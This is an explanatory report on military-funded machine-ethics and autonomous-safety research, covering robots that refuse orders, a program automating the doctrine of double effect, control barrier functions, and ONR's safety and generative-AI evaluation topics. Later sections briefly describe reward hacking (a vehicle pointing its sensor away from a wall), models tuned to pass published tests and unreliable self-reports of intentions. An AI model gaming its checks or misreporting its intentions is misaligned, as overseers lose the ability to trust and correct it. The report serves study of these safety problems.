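4. the robot's social role obliges it to do what this person asks;
5. doing it would not violate any norm.

The software handles the last two conditions with a short rule, under which the robot adopts a goal if it has an obligation to pursue it and no permission to leave it undone. A supervisor's order creates an obligation, except for certain goals that only an administrator can order. Possible harm to anyone, including the robot, gives permission to leave the goal undone, which cancels the duty to obey but does not forbid the action.

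In the demonstration, a small humanoid robot called a Nao stands near the edge of a table. The operator tells it to sit down and stand up, and it does both. Then the operator tells it to walk forward. The robot has no information about danger yet, so it accepts the goal and starts its routine for moving one meter, which begins by turning on the sonar. The sonar detects no surface ahead. The routine stops, the software records why, and the robot answers that it can't walk forward because there is no support.

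The operator repeats the order. The robot has now stored the fact that support is missing, and a rule links walking forward without support to possible harm. This time the robot objects that walking forward is unsafe and doesn't start the routine. The operator promises to catch it. The rule about edges allows exceptions, and the robot accepts the promise as one, so it walks forward when the operator gives the order again.

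The earlier refusal reported a failed action, so only the refusal after the repeated order came from the rules about norms. The robot accepts the operator's promise to catch it, but the published rules don't check whether the operator is able to do so or is telling the truth. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* pointed out that the robot swaps the second and third of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which rank obedience to humans above a robot's self-preservation.

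Briggs and Scheutz also showed a robot refusing to walk into an obstacle and refusing an order from someone without the authority to give it. They call all of these demonstrations proof of concept. They planned to have online raters judge the robot's answers to a range of orders, and to run trials in which people told a Nao to knock down towers of soda cans, but the paper reports no results from either. The paper has no funding acknowledgment, and its only link to the grant is its listing on the project's web page.

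The robot needed a specific rule for the edge of a table, and it would need another for every other way an action can cause harm. Even its explanations came from a function that the researchers had written case by case. When the grant began, Bringsjord had said that no finite set of rules written in advance could cover every situation in war. He proposed that a robot run a very fast ethical check on all its decisions and start slower, deeper reasoning whenever the check found a problem.

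Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who also worked on ethical robots with Pentagon money, was more pessimistic. In the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot*, he said there was no way to give machines human moral reasoning any time soon. He preferred to find narrow situations, such as clearing rooms or protecting a perimeter, in which engineers could define the right actions.

The team replied that robots should learn most of their norms. In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil argue that the human norm system is flexible in what it learns, organized, responsive to context and continually updated, and they ask how to build the same capacity into a robot. Later papers from the project dealt with learning norms in changing contexts and resolving conflicts between them. But Malle and Scheutz also thought success was more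 likely with a manageable set of norms and settings, such as caring for elderly people at home. This is quite close to Arkin's position, though their example is a care robot rather than a sentry.

### The doctrine of double effect as a program

Rensselaer's announcement of the grant gives the example of a robot medic that comes across a Marine with a broken femur. Without traction, internal bleeding could kill the Marine, but applying traction will cause extreme pain. May the robot do it? The doctrine of double effect is an old principle for deciding when someone may do good at the price of doing harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, state it as follows:

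1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a set amount.
3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not have had to act.

The medic could apply traction, since the pain does nothing to stop the bleeding. Two other groups had already programmed versions of the doctrine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used a richer logic that can represent what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. They paired it with a program that searches for proofs in that logic. They left out the fifth condition because it requires reasoning about what the agent would have preferred in other circumstances, which is hard to compute.

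They tested the program on two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a runaway trolley will kill two people on the track unless the agent stops it by pushing a third person in front of it, which will kill that person. The program first looks for a proof that pushing is forbidden and finds none. It then simulates the scene with and without the push. Each death counts as −1, so one death in place of two is a gain of 1, which exceeds the required margin of 0.5.

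The program then checks the agent's intentions. The researchers had given the agent an obligation to save the two people, and from this the program derives an intention to save them. It finds no proof that the agent intends the third person's death, so pushing passes the tests up to this point.

The program tests whether the harm is a means by deleting every statement that mentions the third person from its description of the scene and checking whether the two people still survive. They don't, because nothing is left to stop the trolley. The program concludes that the agent would be using the third person as a means, so the push fails the test.

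In the other version, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track where the third person is standing. With that person deleted, the trolley still turns away from the two on the main track, so the death is a side effect and switching passes. The check on means took 0.49 seconds for switching and 0.055 seconds for pushing.

Deleting a whole person is a crude way to test whether that person was used as a means. Someone could defend the push by saying that the person's body stops the trolley and the death is only a side effect. The program doesn't test this defense, because it removes the body and the death together. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their definition is imperfect and give the example of hitting a window with a bat. The window is part of both the cause and the effect, so deleting everything involved in the blow also deletes the window that was supposed to break.

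A larger problem is that the researchers made most of the moral judgments before the program started. They supplied the obligation to save the two people, the value of a life and the margin. Each scene also took nearly 40 formulas to describe. The program cannot handle uncertainty, which is a serious gap for a robot on a battlefield, and its search for a proof may never end because the logic is so expressive.

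Govindarajulu and Bringsjord justify their choice of doctrine partly by the finding that ordinary people's choices follow it, whatever their background. The blame experiments complicate this justification because the doctrine permits switching but does not by itself require it. A robot that did not switch could therefore comply with the doctrine while doing what people blame robots for most.

The program also needs information about what a machine intends. Suppose two self-driving cars each have to hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs. Only the other car complies, even though they behave identically. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say their check could be added to any kind of system, including a deep neural network, as long as the system exposes its intentions and prohibitions. They accept that a complete black box is impossible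 to verify, and that asking one to report its intentions means relying on the report being truthful. Today's large language models are much closer to that black box than to the logical agent in the trolley test.

The paper acknowledges ONR funding but gives no grant number. Rensselaer's announcement lists both authors as members of the MURI team, so the funding probably came from this grant, though ONR could have paid them in other ways.

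### Later work

*Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a survey, describes the program as one way of putting the doctrine into practice, alongside a system of explicit rules by Berreby and colleagues. Bringsjord's group later applied the doctrine to simulated shootings in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021). One of its two simulations starts from a formal account in which killing is wrong because it ends the victim's chance of reaching any future goal. The later work still assumes that someone has already classified actions as forbidden or allowed and put a value on their effects. Meanwhile, Scheutz joined a Texas-led MURI team on certifying autonomous systems that learn.

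The Office of Naval Research's *Naval Cybernetics*, which refers applicants to a fiscal 2025 call for proposals, still lists computational moral cognition among its research interests. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military technology, has a related program named ASIMOV. It funds benchmarks to measure how well autonomous systems built by others handle ethically difficult situations. Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) announced a contract shared with the University of New South Wales.

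DARPA's budget request included $5 million for ASIMOV, with $22 million to follow in 2025, according to The New Republic. The weapons makers RTX and Lockheed Martin were among the companies that won shares of the work. A philosopher from a losing team compared the news to a headline in *The Onion*, because RTX, formerly Raytheon, would be working out the ethics of weapons it would make itself.

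## Safety of autonomous systems that learn: the 2021 and 2025 competitions

In 2021, ONR awarded $7.5 million over five years to a team led by Northeastern University that sought safety guarantees for machines that learn. Rensselaer's double-effect program could check only a machine that exposed its intentions and prohibitions. A learning machine gets much of its behavior from data and may keep changing after its designers finish. ONR returned to this problem in its fiscal 2025 competition with a broader idea of safety. In the fiscal 2026 competition, which opened in March 2025, it asked for ways to evaluate large generative AI models.

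### The Northeastern award

The project is called Control and Learning Enabled Verifiable Robust AI (CLEVR-AI). The Department of Defense's *FY2021 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* lists Mario Sznaier, an electrical engineer at Northeastern, as principal investigator. His partners were at Johns Hopkins, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Michigan.

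In *AI can't land a plane on the Hudson River in an emergency* (Ramjug, 2021), Sznaier said he could build a car that learned about its environment by bumping into buildings or people, but nobody would accept it. He wanted AI that could guarantee never to harm a human and could also cope with situations outside its training, such as the 2009 emergency in which an airline captain landed on the Hudson River after birds disabled the engines. His military example was a drone that has been shot and must work out in flight whether it can still finish its mission and get home.

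The team planned to combine machine learning with control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, such as an airplane on autopilot. Control engineers can often prove how a system will behave, but only if they have a good enough mathematical model of it. Machine learning can work without such a model, but its failures are hard to predict.

Control theory can also show that some learning systems will never work. The University of Michigan's *$7.5M MURI to make dynamic AI smarter and safer* gives the example of parallel parking with partial sensing. The car has to remember how far through the maneuver it is to choose between forward and reverse. A feedforward neural network can't do this, even with more training data, because it reacts only to its current input.

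The eight-person team included biologists who study electric fish. Sznaier hoped to learn from the fish how a machine could move in ways that improve what it senses.

### Keeping a vehicle away from a wall

A common way to guarantee safety is a barrier function, a quantity that is positive while a system is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. A controller limits how fast this quantity may fall, and the limit gets stricter as the system approaches the edge.

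Suppose that a vehicle must stay at least 2 meters from a wall. The barrier function is its remaining margin, meaning the distance minus 2 meters. The designer decides that the vehicle may use up no more than half of this margin per second:

speed toward the wall ≤ 0.5 × (distance − 2)

If the sensor might overstate the distance by as much as 1 meter, the controller has to subtract another meter before calculating the limit.

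| Sensor reading | Limit with an exact sensor | Limit if the sensor may overstate by 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 4 m/s | 3.5 m/s |
| 6 m | 2 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 4 m | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 3 m | 0.5 m/s | 0 m/s |

With an exact sensor, a vehicle that starts 10 meters away and always moves at the limit has a margin of 8 meters at first, about 2.9 meters after two seconds, and about 1.1 meters after four. The margin keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) gives the general result that a system with a valid barrier function can be kept safe.

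This method works well with machine learning because the barrier doesn't depend on where the original command came from. *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the controller stays as close as it can to that command. If a learned policy outputs a command of 3 m/s at a distance of 10 meters, the vehicle travels at 3 m/s, but at 4 meters the controller cuts the same command to 1 m/s.

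The guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the vehicle is. At 10 meters and 4 m/s, the vehicle must slow down by 2 m/s every second to stay within the limit. If the brakes are too weak for that, the margin is not a valid barrier function for this vehicle at that speed, and the designer needs a stricter limit.

Sensor error is harder to handle when a neural network estimates the distance, because the network's errors may be difficult to bound. In *Learning Barrier Functions with Memory for Robust Safe Navigation* (2020), Long, Qian and colleagues trained networks on distance measurements as a robot moved through an unknown environment. Their safety rule allows for error in the estimated distance and in how that estimate changes from place to place.

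Barrier functions are older than the Northeastern grant. Two other ONR awards helped pay for *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020). *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the use of barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, an experimental fighter jet.

### A safe controller from noisy data

In *Robust Data-Driven Safe Control using Density Functions*, partly supported by the Northeastern grant, Zheng, Dai and colleagues (2023) studied how to control a system safely when its equations are unknown. Their method starts from measurements of how the system moves under different commands. Because the measurements contain errors, many different equations could have produced them. Zheng and colleagues look for a single controller that is safe for all of these equations, even when outside disturbances push the system around,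 whereas an engineer would normally use only the equations that fit best.

The safety proof uses a density function, a close relative of the barrier function. It is at least zero wherever the system may start and negative in the forbidden region. The controller must make its value rise whenever it reaches zero, so the system cannot cross into the negative part. Searching for a barrier function and a controller together is difficult because the calculation multiplies unknowns together. With a density function, the search becomes convex, which roughly means that a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only the best among those nearby.

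In the main simulation, the system had two variables and two circular forbidden regions. Zheng and colleagues designed the controller from 80 noisy data points and then simulated 30 runs. Some runs entered a forbidden region when the system had no controller, but none did with their controller.

They designed a second controller from the same data, which allowed for errors in that data but assumed that there would be no disturbances in operation. It was safe in a simulation without disturbances, but when they added some, several runs entered a forbidden region.

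The 30 runs only illustrate the method. The guarantee comes from the proof, which requires the designer to know the general form of the equations (here, polynomials of degree three at most), the maximum size of the errors and disturbances, and the exact location of the forbidden region. Even then, the algorithm may fail to find a controller. This setting is much simpler than that of a car that detects pedestrians through a camera, and the largest system in the paper has three variables.

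### A neural network that tracks unknown systems

*Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?* (Balim, Du and colleagues, 2023) approached the problem from the machine-learning side. The paper names CLEVR-AI alongside the grant number that Zheng and colleagues cite, which ties both papers to the project. The ONR grant funded two of the four authors, and the Army Research Office funded the other two.

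A controller has to predict what a system will do next. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which gives the best possible predictions for linear systems with a certain kind of random noise if it has the system's equations. Balim and colleagues wanted to know whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, could do as well without the equations.

The researchers trained a transformer on data from 20,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 new ones. In the basic linear test, the transformer made larger errors than the Kalman filter at first but matched it after about 20 time steps, once it had seen enough of each system's behavior to adapt. It also predicted the motion of a simulated quadcopter much better than a version of the filter designed for nonlinear systems.

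One of the tests resembles Sznaier's damaged drone. Halfway through each run, the researchers replaced the system with another randomly generated one. The transformer's errors jumped and then fell back to their earlier level, though more slowly than at the start because its input still contained data from the old system. A real drone might crash before the errors fell. Damage could also make the drone behave unlike anything in the training data, and Balim and colleagues report that the transformer did worse when the test systems differed from the training systems.

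They also prove a limit on the transformer's average error. The gap between the trained transformer and the best possible one shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the amount of training data, so halving the gap takes about four times as much data. The result is much weaker than a guarantee that a machine will never harm anyone, because a low average error is compatible with a few very bad predictions.

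Both papers report simulations. The project's plans included tests at Michigan's outdoor drone laboratory and its 32-acre site for automated vehicles.

### What ONR wanted in the fiscal 2025 competition

The fiscal 2025 edition of ONR's *Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative (MURI)* included the topic "Safety of Intelligent Autonomous Systems under Dynamic Conditions". The topic description begins with famous science fiction novels, evidently Asimov's, in which robots designed to prevent harm cause it after developing beliefs their designers did not expect.

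ONR doubted that testing could prevent this in real machines. Military systems have to work in emergencies, with damaged equipment and against enemies. The possible situations are too numerous and unpredictable for engineers to test or simulate them all.

A formal proof can cover every situation that fits its assumptions. But ONR thought that proofs could not establish sufficient safety margins in a way that was practical, worked for large systems and did not restrict military use too much. For example, if the sensor on the vehicle near the wall may overstate distance by 1 meter, the vehicle has to stop at a reading of 3 meters, even when the reading is correct and it has a meter to spare. Several such allowances could make a provably safe robot almost useless.

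ONR praised methods that enforce limits while a system is running and keep it out of "known unsafe states". Barrier functions fit this description well. Dangers that nobody has identified in advance remain a problem, and they are the main difference between this topic and the work of Zheng and colleagues.

In the description, ONR also criticized how AI developers approach alignment, which means making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. ONR wrote that in practice developers apply the idea narrowly, through "subjective human preference ratings or other tuning". People compare a system's outputs, and developers train the system to produce more of what those people prefer. ONR worried that this approach could hide risks that appear only outside the test cases.

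For example, raters might watch recordings of different versions of a firefighting robot and prefer the one that puts out fires fastest. If that version always leaves the door open behind it, the raters may not notice or care, because the door makes no difference in small test fires. In a large fire, the open door could let in air and spread the flames. More ratings of small fires would not reveal the problem. This is a reasonable criticism of relying on ratings alone, but it applies to almost any method that judges a system by its behavior in tests.

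ONR preferred researchers to start from systems safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. It wanted them to measure safety margins in several ways, including the time left to act before an accident becomes unavoidable. These measurements matter most when conditions change slowly. As the vehicle's brakes wear out, it needs more distance to stop before the wall, although its sensor shows nothing unusual. ONR wanted methods that would detect such a loss of margin in time to prevent an accident.

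It also called for better ways to specify what a system should do, partly to prevent reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended. For example, if designers reward the vehicle for speed and penalize any sensor reading below 2 meters, it might learn to point the sensor away from the wall and drive at full speed. A barrier function using the same sensor would not stop it, because the margin would appear large. The designers would have to anticipate this and add an independent measurement of distance or a rule about where the sensor points. The topic description does not propose a solution.

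### The Texas-led project

In February 2026, the University of Texas at Austin announced a MURI project led by Ufuk Topcu, an aerospace engineer. *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Levy 2026) lists the other members as Elias Bareinboim of Columbia, Matthew Bolton of Virginia, Cody Fleming of Iowa State, Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts, whose earlier MURI team worked on robots that refuse orders.

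Levy does not name the project's topic or sponsor, but it very probably belongs to ONR's fiscal 2025 safety topic. No other title among that competition's 26 topics concerns the safety of autonomous systems, and the project's two example uses, shipboard firefighting and underwater mine countermeasures, are naval.

The team is studying dynamic certification. In traditional certification, an authority evaluates a system once, against fixed assumptions. Under dynamic certification, it approves particular uses in particular conditions and keeps revising that approval. For a robot that fights fires on ships, the process might work like this:

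1. Designers, officers and crew agree on a limited first use, such as looking for fires in an empty compartment while the ship is in port.
2. Engineers model and test the robot in those conditions and estimate the risk.
3. If the risk is acceptable, the authority approves that use and no other.
4. The robot works within those limits while the crew records its mistakes and near misses.
5. The authority uses these records to extend the approval, perhaps to carrying a hose at sea, or to restrict it.
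6. After a software update, new learning or a change in what the crew expects, the authority checks whether the old evidence still applies.

The team has divided its research into three parts. The first covers how to describe what different people expect of a safe system and how those expectations change. The second covers verification methods that let a system keep learning while it maintains a measurable safety margin. The third covers how guarantees weaken outside the tested conditions. Step 5 depends on this third part because every extension of the approval takes the robot somewhere new. These are plans, and Levy reports no results yet.

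Relying on human judgment may be a weakness. Levy says certification depends partly on people's evolving views of risk, but ONR warned in its topic description that human intuitions about safety are often wrong. After a year without an accident, a crew may accept behavior it would have rejected at first. If the authority treats this acceptance as evidence that the robot can do more, the process could gradually reduce the safety margin, which is the kind of slow change ONR wanted researchers to detect. The team will need a way to tell whether people have learned more about a risk or merely got used to it.

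### How far the comparison with clinical trials holds

Levy compares dynamic certification to clinical trials, which test a treatment in limited conditions first and expand as evidence accumulates. The comparison supports starting with uses where failure would do little harm, and it shows that passing an early stage does not justify unlimited use.

But a robot that learns changes from one stage of a trial to the next, while a drug normally stays the same. Evidence gathered in port may therefore be about an earlier version of the robot than the one at sea. Regulators would have to decide how much a robot can change before it counts as a new one. Freezing its software during each stage would help, but it would also prevent some of the adaptation that the project is meant to allow.

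Collecting enough evidence is also hard. If a robot completes 300 independent fire drills without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 drills without a dangerous failure. Serious fires are rare, and drills may not resemble them closely. Testing many robots at once would be faster, but if they all run the same software, they may all have the same fault. In mine countermeasures, an enemy can also study the robot and change the mines in response.

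Staged approval would still be safer than sending an untested robot into a large fire. But because of these differences, approval should rest on models and proofs as well as on a record of successful trials.

### Evaluating generative AI

For fiscal 2026, ONR included a topic called "Evaluation and Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI". These systems are harder to test than an image classifier, which researchers can check against correct labels. There is often no single correct answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers each time. ONR wanted methods that could evaluate any trained model quickly and then keep monitoring it. It tentatively listed five properties to measure:

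- reliability, or the accuracy of the answers;
- robustness, or whether the answers stay consistent when the wording of the prompt changes;
- trustworthiness, meaning that answers are not misleading, since misleading answers might point to hidden bias or tampering;
- expertise, or the range of solutions the model can offer;
- helpfulness, which may include giving steps toward a solution that the model can't reach at first.

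A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, which a single overall score would not show. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer however the user phrases the question is robust but unreliable.

ONR proposed a set of tests modeled on medicine, where doctors can test whether a brain is working properly without fully understanding it. Researchers could perhaps test a model in the same way for a "disorder", such as a tendency to hallucinate, or make things up. One suggestion was to look for patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany hallucinations or evasive answers.

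The tests would have to be long enough to catch rare faults. If a model invents a source in 1 percent of its answers, a test of 100 independent answers has only a 63 percent chance of including one. The medical analogy also has a weakness. Patients don't usually prepare for a brain scan, but a developer can tune a model on the published tests until it passes, and its faults may then appear only outside those tests. ONR had found much the same problem with preference ratings a year earlier. Keeping some tests secret and replacing them regularly would reduce the problem.

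ONR was also unsure who should evaluate the models. Human ratings are subjective, and only a few companies can afford enough of them. ONR thought people might soon be unable to understand some of the models' solutions, in which case human standards could hold back useful work. But it feared that letting models evaluate and monitor themselves could create "an AI Frankenstein". It left open the right balance between human and AI evaluation, and asked which evaluations people could safely hand over to AI and how they should train and monitor the AI evaluators.

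It also suggested recruiting many thousands of human evaluators and using social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual judgments into a group decision. This could reduce the effect of individual bias but would not help much with a solution that none of the evaluators understands. People can check some results without following the reasoning, for example by running a program or measuring a new material's strength. Self-evaluation is riskier where no such check exists, or where the result comes too late to prevent harm.
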